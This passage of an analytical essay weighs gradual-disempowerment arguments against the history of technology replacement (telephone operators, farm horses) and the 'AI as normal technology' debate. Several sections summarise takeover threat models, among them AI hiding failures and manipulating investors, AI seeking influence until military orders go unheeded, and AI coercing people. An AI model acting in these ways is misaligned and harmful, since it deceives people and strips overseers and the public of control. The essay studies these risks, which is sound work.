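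These are fair criticisms of how smoothly the story unfolds. But a strike works only while employers can't easily do without the strikers, so resistance would have its best chance during the mixed period. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries that give up AI's economic benefits to protect people's influence could fall behind those that don't.

### Full employment without leverage

Borretti also imagines a future in which AI runs the factories, drives the trucks and fights the wars, but there is no mass unemployment. People move into jobs where customers want a human being, such as nursing, therapy, teaching, craft brewing and live performance. Borretti quotes Alex Imas, who calls this the relational sector. These jobs might be more pleasant and better paid than the old ones, but they would give workers little leverage, because a strike by podcasters, for example, would not stop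 the factories, the trucks or the wars. The few people who gave orders to armed AI systems would hold power, and Borretti expects those systems to take power from them before long.

The argument is weaker for care work than for podcasts. A strike by nurses would endanger patients. A strike by childcare workers would keep parents at home, which today hurts employers and the government because other people depend on the parents' work. If nobody depended on that work, a childcare strike would still be miserable for families, but it would pressure the government mainly through the families' votes.

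Votes may count for more than Borretti's theory allows. The essay itself notes that retired people in Western countries have great political power without having jobs. Borretti explains this by saying that the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos. People can therefore keep political influence after they stop being economically useful, at least while others whom the state needs support the same rules. No country has shown what happens when the state needs hardly anyone.

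Borretti lists institutional inertia as the most likely reason the prediction might fail, followed by the possibility that people and AI will continue to have different strengths. Borretti also admits that the theory is hard to test in advance because, if it is right, democracies could carry on normally until AI had replaced people in all material work.

### Losing influence without losing the job

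In an earlier version of the story, people keep both their positions and their property. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals people actually care about. Police forces would bring down the number of complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating the public. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having an effect on the world. People would notice and fix some of these problems, until the fixes became too complicated for humans to reason about.

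This version requires AI to replace human judgement, but most human labour could remain. Investors and legislators keep their formal power but gradually lose their effective power. Christiano's post also describes a more abrupt ending, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and military leaders find one day that an order has no effect. This ending requires armed forces that already depend heavily on machines.

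Mixed teams of people and AI could also change what institutions do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, raises the possibility that such teams outperform people working alone but reflect human values less well in their work. Competition would then favour these teams, and important work would gradually become less aligned with what people value, even with people still doing some of it.

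*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. As long as AI can't run without people, people could in principle stop working and demand their influence back. The part of the argument for gradual disempowerment that depends most on people being replaced is therefore the claim that the loss will be permanent.

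People's dependence on AI might still stop them from trying. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a hospital that saves 200 lives a week with AI and 100 without it, so removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die every week. It also gives a historical example. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned that this would be expensive and dangerous, and the president instead asked people to dim their lights for a minute. MIRI acknowledges that a tribute is a much weaker reason than a threat to humanity. But governments would first have to agree that the threat was real, and a long mixed period would give people time to become more dependent on AI.

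### Does AI have to gain power at people's expense?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks whether people must lose power if AI gains it. The answer depends on the kind of power. Power over people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, and if AI has this power illegitimately, people have lost some of theirs. But one party can gain the power to achieve things without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and patients also gain years to pursue their own plans.

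Bales points out that the standard argument for expecting AI to seek power is about the power to achieve things, because money and technology are useful for almost any goal. For people to lose out, AI would also have to take resources they need, or use its power to control them or shape the future without them. People might lose their say over civilisation but still be able to live well. Bales imagines AI systems running the rest of the galaxy while people keep most of the Earth, which resembles relative disempowerment.

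Bales complicates the idea that people are safer when AI needs them. An AI system has a reason to control people while their labour is useful to it or their resistance could threaten it. A weak system couldn't control them, and a very strong one might not need to. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone", though such a zone may not exist. Only part of this argument applies to gradual disempowerment, because Bales is mainly discussing AI systems that actively seize power.

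If it exists, it overlaps with the mixed period, when people's labour gives them bargaining power but also gives AI a motive to coerce them. Coercion isn't inevitable, because paying people may work better, just as countries often gain more from trade than from war. A system with no use for people would have less reason to control them, but also less reason to avoid harming them.

### Is gradual disempowerment a separate risk?

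The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the most convincing versions of the story are really about misaligned AI or a few people gaining too much power. If wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and other capital, and AI could invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could keep making more of them until those wages barely covered computing costs, and governments could tax what the systems earned. The owners of capital would still be the main customers, so culture would have to appeal to them.

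Most people could lose influence in this world because ownership is so unequal. But Davidson doesn't see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, would lose theirs if their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

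Carl Shulman had raised a related doubt in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that halfway cases wouldn't last, because fairly well-aligned AI would quickly help people align AI better, while people who could no longer correct it would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that this stage could be brief, perhaps about a year before robots took over, but he focused on it because it was people's last chance to prevent the outcome.

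Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who now has almost no say in how the government spends it. Property also depends on a state willing to protect it. Another of the paper's authors added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

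Kulveit also expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, while the politicians in charge merely approve its decisions. Davidson asked why those politicians wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. A commenter questioned the royal example because English kings lost much of their power through violence. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

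Another reply from the paper's side was that leaders might knowingly give up the future, for example by accepting a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI do as it pleased afterwards. Safe AI might also perform worse than unsafe AI, and competition could then discourage people from using safe AI even if they knew how to build it. Davidson would count some of these cases as misalignment, so the disagreement is partly about what "misalignment" means.

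Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In the resulting scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and people come to accept AI systems that devote more than 99% of their resources to worthless aims of their own. Davidson still thinks this is unlikely, partly because people would have time to see the problem developing and respond.

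Even if gradual disempowerment isn't a separate risk, replacing people affects how bad the other risks are, because owners can ignore workers more easily when they don't need them. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. One of the paper's authors agreed, noting that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens. There are exceptions, such as the Khmer Rouge, which killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in the 1970s even though the country's economy ran almost entirely on Cambodians' labour.

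## How often have new technologies replaced old ones?

New technologies have often replaced old ones, but this has usually taken decades, and the organisation that used the old technology has often outlived it. It is hard to be more exact about how often replacement has happened, because the large datasets on diffusion, the spread of a technology among users after its invention, track the new technology and don't show when the old one disappeared. They are good evidence of how fast new technologies spread, but evidence about what disappeared comes from individual cases, such as the American telephone operator and the American farm horse.

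### How long do technologies take to spread?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, electricity and the internet. It estimated that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimated an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The two averages are close partly because the second paper reused much of the first paper's data and method.

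Adoption lags have become much shorter, a trend that began long before computers. In the WIPO data, the average lag is more than 115 years for spinning machinery and for steam and motor ships, about 50 years for telephones and electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. In a 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn calculated that a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter.

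The real acceleration may be smaller than these figures suggest. The lag for solar power is measured from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell, and averages 56 years. The lag for 4G is measured from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, which leaves out the years of development. The 4G data also count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. And very long lags can't show up yet for recent technologies, because not enough time has passed.

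An adoption lag measures less than its name suggests. Comin and Hobijn don't look up the year in which a country bought its first steamship. They infer a starting year from how the growth in use slows down. Leaving out their adjustments for national income, the equation is:

log of use = country's level + steady trend + b × ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year, T is the year of adoption, and b is a constant for each technology. The last term adds b/(t − T) to the growth rate, which is b/5 five years after adoption and b/50 after fifty. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country must have adopted the technology recently. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

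The method often fails. In their draft, Comin and Hobijn kept only about two-thirds of their estimates, and Fink and colleagues kept 57%. The discarded estimates included cases in which a country seemed to have adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

Even a good estimate of when a country adopted a technology doesn't show how much the country uses it. Japan adopted steam and motor ships later than Argentina but came to use them more heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened.

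In any one country, old and new technologies only begin to coexist when the adoption lag ends, so an average lag of 41 or 45 years does not estimate how long they coexist. The averages also don't represent the leading countries well. The United States adopted steamships 25 years after the first American patent, while the average country took more than a century.

Another measure, which starts and ends later, is the time a technology takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its eventual ceiling in a country. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, using an expanded version of HATCH, a historical dataset with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each series and kept 1,750 that fitted well. For a curve with steepness k, the time is 2 ln 9 ÷ k years, or about 4.4/k. The median k was 0.16, which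 gives 27.5 years.

In this dataset too, newer technologies spread faster. The trend line for spreading time falls from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to about 7 years for one first sold in 2011. Technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that didn't, which suggests that incumbents hold newcomers back. But no combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, so the patterns can't predict much about any single technology. The dataset also leaves out technologies that never reached the market. Spread is measured against the new technology's own ceiling, which may be far below the whole market, so a technology can finish spreading while its older rival is still more widely used.

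### AT&T and its telephone operators

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T was the largest company in the United States and ran most of the country's telephones. At first, every call went through an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to connect calls instead. The story goes that he did so because the local operator, who was married to a rival undertaker, was diverting his calls.

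AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. The dial system served 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978, almost ninety years after Strowger's invention. By then, AT&T had begun to replace its mechanical switches with digital ones.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why AT&T took so long to automate the work of its telephone operators. The company seemed well placed to do it, since it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew about the invention. It also had a strong reason to, because a network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. AT&T needed more operators per subscriber as cities grew, and an internal forecast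 in 1930 warned that it would soon need most of the eligible young women.

Part of the delay was technical. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it was no better or cheaper than operators. But the company had also built the rest of its business around the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers. The company eventually solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.

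Each conversion needed new telephones, new directories and new wiring, and sometimes a new building. AT&T had to teach its customers to dial, and some resented doing the operator's job. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, although the final switch to the new wires took only a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines its own task with the shared task of connecting calls. Automating either task reduces the activity's cost by α/2. Doing both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, saves β because the tasks then fit together. Suppose α is 0.20, β is 0.15, and the activity would cost 1 without savings.

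| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Only the connecting of calls | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |

Automating the operators alone would raise costs, even though automating everything would cut them by almost a quarter, not counting the cost of the machines. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2. A firm in this position may do nothing for years and then change a great deal at once, so a long delay doesn't show that the eventual change will be small.

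The model explains the slow start better than the slow finish. AT&T's engineers were recommending dial service for large cities by 1917, but the last exchange didn't change over until sixty years later. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this delay mainly to the small size of the remaining markets. Because possible connections grow with the square of the number of subscribers, automation saved far more in a city than in a village. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller places.

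AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a competitive firm might have automated faster. But state-run services were slow too. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia made the same change between 1912 and 1991.

At AT&T, telephone operators and machines coexisted for six decades across the country, but mostly in different towns. In a small or medium-sized city, most of the local operators' work usually disappeared in one night. National figures can therefore make the change look more gradual than it was locally.

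### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed women who worked as telephone operators. Women who changed their names when they married are hard to trace across census records, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put together online. They compared operators in cities that changed to dial telephones with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

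After a city changed over, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80%. The city's young women were no less likely to have a job in later years, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Ten years later, however, women who had been operators at the changeover were less likely to be working than similar women in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.

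Machines connected local calls, but operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and requests for information. These jobs were harder and went to older, more experienced women. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the new equipment also created work for technicians, who were mostly men.

Newspapers reported the operators' job losses, and the operators' unions confronted AT&T's executives at hearings in Congress. The conversions continued anyway until the Second World War interrupted them.

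### Do old technologies pile up instead?

Some historians think people exaggerate how often new technologies replace old ones. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton argues that histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people actually use. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses. At the end of the twentieth century, the world made about 100 million bicycles a year and about 40 million cars.

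In *More and More and More* (2024), Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that people kept using more wood, coal and oil, although the usual history of energy describes an age of each in turn. Use of all three grew partly because each new fuel created demand for the older ones. Coal miners needed timber to hold up tunnel roofs, and by the early twentieth century British mines used more wood each year than Britain had burned as fuel in the mid-eighteenth century. Oil companies and carmakers need steel, and most steelmakers need coal.

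World totals support Fressoz. Our World in Data combines historical estimates by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil with recent statistics. In these figures, energy from wood and other traditional biomass nearly doubled between 1900 and the early 2020s, and energy from coal grew about eightfold.

But the amount of something can rise while its share of the total falls sharply. In the same figures, traditional biomass fell from about half of the world's energy to about 6%, and coal from nearly half to about a quarter. Telephone operators are a smaller example. The American telephone industry employed about 140,000 of them in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, even though machines had taken over almost a third of AT&T's telephones by then. The network was growing so fast that the number of operators rose while machines took over more of their work.

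Neither totals nor shares are enough by themselves. The climate responds to how much coal people burn, whatever share of their energy it provides, and an operator looking for work in 1930 would have cared about the number of jobs. Shares are more useful for judging who or what the system depends on, but they can mislead too. Pit props supplied none of a mine's energy, but the mine couldn't operate without them. Fressoz's examples of dependence are therefore stronger evidence against replacement than the growing totals.

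World totals can also hide replacement in one country. Coal produced about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. Fressoz could answer that Britain still imports goods from countries that burn coal. That is a good point about emissions, but other sources have still replaced coal in British electricity generation.

### Horses and tractors

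The number of working horses and their share of pulling power both collapsed. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) used census and farm records to trace how American farmers switched from animals to tractors. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, while tractors rose to about a million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960. The last column of the table shows tractors' share of the available pulling power.

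| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

The date at which the horse era ended depends heavily on which column is used. In 1940, three times as many farms had a horse or mule as had a tractor, but tractors already provided most of the power. In 1959, almost a third of farms still kept animals, which provided about 3% of farm power. Counting the farms that still had animals would have missed most of the change.

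Many farmers used both tractors and draft animals for a time. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, an earlier version of their article, explain this largely by the limits of the first tractors, which were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. Farmers kept horses for that job.

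Manufacturers then removed the horse's remaining advantages one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 could work between crop rows and power the equipment it pulled. In 1932, one manufacturer introduced rubber tyres, which made tractors better at hauling, another of the horse's jobs. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. By 1954, farms with only tractors outnumbered farms with both tractors and horses by almost two to one. Sharing the work with tractors was a stage in the horse's replacement, as layering was for the hereditary peers in the House of Lords.

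Counting animals also makes the change look slower than it was. A farmer who would never buy another horse may keep the one in the stable because it is paid for and has years of work left. Taking this into account, Olmstead and Rhode argue that farmers adopted the new technology much faster than historians had thought. Off the farm, horses had pulled carts and worked in mines, and their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

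Horses were also expensive to keep once farmers had an alternative. Farm animals ate the produce of about 22% of the country's harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. As farmers got rid of their horses, they could use that land to grow food and fibre for people.

The United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, with more of them on farms than in 1960. Nearly all were kept for recreation. Tractors had replaced working horses, but someone who looked only at the number of animals could miss this because the number had recovered.

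### What went and what stayed

Whether these cases count as replacement depends on whether we mean the tool, the occupation or the institution, because their outcomes differed.

| | Telephone calls | Farm power |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | AT&T's manual local exchanges had all gone by 1978 | Horses stopped working but survived as recreational animals |
| Occupation | Operators lost local calls but kept some harder tasks | Farmers remained, but many farm jobs disappeared |
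| Institution | AT&T remained the dominant telephone company into the 1980s | Farms remained, but there were fewer of them and they were larger |

AT&T kept its customers, wires and monopoly, but this did very little for the workers it removed, who had once made up more than half of its staff. When a typical city changed to dial, employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30%, while the number of managers rose slightly.

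Farms are a less clear case of replacement, because farming survived while many individual farms didn't. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor saved the work of at least 1.7 million people a year, which accounts for about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Steckel and White put the number of people working on American farms at 13 million in 1910 and about 6 million a century later. The average farm had about two workers in both 1910 and 1960, so most of the lost jobs disappeared with whole farms. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor.

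Whether farming survived as an institution would depend on whether we looked at a farm that had closed or one that had bought its neighbour's land. The same problem would arise if AI greatly reduced the number of law firms but left the legal profession's rules unchanged.

In both cases, people also kept the authority to decide. AT&T's managers chose which exchanges to convert, and farmers chose when to sell their horses. Telephone switches and tractors replaced the labour of operators and animals, but they could not set prices, hire staff or buy land, and people continued to run the institutions that used them. Replacement means more than this in the AI threat models that depend on it.

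## Does the history of earlier technologies carry over to AI?

The history of earlier technologies is probably a good guide to how long AI will take to replace people across a whole economy. It is a much weaker guide to how soon a few AI companies, ministries or armed forces could come to depend on AI, which is all that most takeover scenarios require.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI itself keeps improving quickly.

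They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread, which may require firms, laws and customs to change. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure and its own limits on speed.

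| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials that give the tool to some people and not others | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
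| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Progress at the first stage is weak evidence of progress at the last. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Safety is one of the strongest limits on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed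 antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

The need to change organisations also slows the effects of new technology. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AT&T was similarly slow to move to dial telephones, which meant rebuilding much of its business.

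The argument about jobs doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Slow diffusion supports their claims about jobs but doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Their claims about misuse depend on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but admit that governments have done little of this so far.

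One can therefore consistently believe that AI will take decades to change most jobs and that it could cause a catastrophe much sooner. The original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission for anyone worried about coups, which depend on what the armed forces do.

### The case that AI is different

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replied that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

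Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed by this kind of figure. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They still consider second opinions a sensible use, since even an unreliable system can help catch errors. The gap between 76% and 12% is too large for timing to explain, and probably reflects what each survey counted as a clinical use.

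AI Futures Project's second argument is that slow adoption elsewhere matters little if the groups most important to its scenario adopt AI quickly. Those groups are the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. The Pentagon had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and 51% of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week. AI Futures Project accepts that adoption is harder in factories, because they need robots and new equipment.

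AI might also speed up its own adoption, which tractors and telephone switches could not do. A very capable system could write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff, and help officials cut the rules that hold it back. This would remove some of the obstacles that earlier technologies met. It would help less with a drug trial that takes three years because researchers need to measure how patients are doing after that time, or with a union that understands the new system and still opposes it.

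A related disagreement is about how much experience AI systems need to learn a task. Narayanan and Kapoor note that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could only expand road tests as fast as safety allowed. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The two decades may reflect how much experience past systems needed, and future systems could need less.

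The most important argument for the fast view is that AI companies may automate their own research before the rest of the economy changes much. They face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. In a footnote to the January 2026 post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems are capable enough. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over the supplier's work.

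This is convincing for research and chip design, which happen largely on computers, but less so for chip factories and power stations. AT&T made its own equipment, so it didn't have to wait for a reluctant supplier, and it still needed decades. Cotra's two-year period also starts only when AI can do the work, which may be a long way off for physical jobs.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, Cotra distinguished the date when AI replaces the last human job from the date when it first has explosive consequences somewhere. The first date depends on the most conservative employers in fields such as medicine and law, whereas people who put AI to harmful uses won't wait for regulators. Takeover scenarios are about the second date, but the history of how technologies spread is mostly evidence about the first.

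Narayanan answered that the effects on the outside world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra then described a company whose AI systems led teams, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. Narayanan said that seeing such a company would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change many of the views under discussion.

Cotra also asked about a future where chief executives are in charge only on paper, because companies that didn't let AI make their decisions would lose to those that did. Narayanan thought we were "definitely headed for that world", though gradually over decades, and doubted that it was a safety risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reasonably asks whether "normal" is the right word for this.

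The exchange shows that slow diffusion doesn't guarantee people much effective power. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people will keep control and that more and more of their work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking it. The job of a chief executive who can't risk disagreeing with the AI formally fits this description. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen at the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

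### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of their agreement depends on the concept of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. It could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

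Both camps expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that when AI takes over one task, the people who did it will usually be able to move to another, and that industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both also accept that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

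This dispute is narrower than the titles of their essays suggest. History is a good guide as long as displaced workers have other jobs to move to. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could still become typists, because no machine could yet do that job. Strong AGI would be able to do the new job too, so people could not adapt in the usual way.

The camps disagree about when AI could stop being a normal technology. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, if it matched top people in most jobs well before it matched them in all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. They think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience of real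 organisations.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They still doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because better design alone can't remove obstacles in the outside world. But their concession means that both sides regard the automation of AI research as a test of their views.

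### How many people use AI?

Using a technology, relying on it and being replaced by it are different things, so the number of users is limited evidence of reliance or replacement. The removal test separates the last two: an industry relies on AI if its output would fall sharply without the AI, and AI has replaced people if output would hardly fall without them. An industry can rely heavily on both AI and people.

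OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users the following month, according to PPC Land. These figures measure only use, and someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who spends all week writing software with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a fair point about influence, but it doesn't show that the official is unnecessary.

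Nearly all programmers use AI coding tools. The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a survey by the software firm DX of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies. It found that 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month, a low threshold that includes occasional users.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI had raised programmers' output by just 3.6% by the end of 2024, and only experienced programmers benefited, even though beginners used it more. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the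 small gain is better evidence that output can rise much less than use than of what AI can do now.

### How much AI research can AI do alone?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

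These numbers support the claim that AI companies adopt their own technology fast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. The company would be unlikely to pay this if the agents did nothing useful, so the spending suggests that it relies on them as well as using them.

The success rates come closer to measuring replacement, but only of individual tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and presumably pick the ones agents are most likely to complete. The figures don't show how much research would continue if the staff left, and OpenAI itself says that humans are still central to AI development. They also don't show agents leading teams or controlling budgets, which is what Narayanan said would be persuasive.

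The success rate on tasks can double while people remain necessary. Suppose, for example, that a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with the same independent chance of succeeding without help.

| Chance of success on each task | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 23% | 0.06% |
| 46% | 2% |
| 90% | 59% |

Real tasks aren't independent, and agents can try again when they fail. But the calculation shows why progress towards replacement could look negligible for a long time and then become rapid. Someone who counted only completed projects would see almost no change between the first two rows, although the second is 32 times higher.

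METR, an outside evaluation group, also sees fast progress. In its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. This is awkward for both camps, which had hoped that better measurement would show which of them was right.

### Why more code hasn't meant many more programs

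The best evidence on what happens between a task and a finished product comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

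The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three at each stage, from raw code to a version users can install.

| What they counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
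| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

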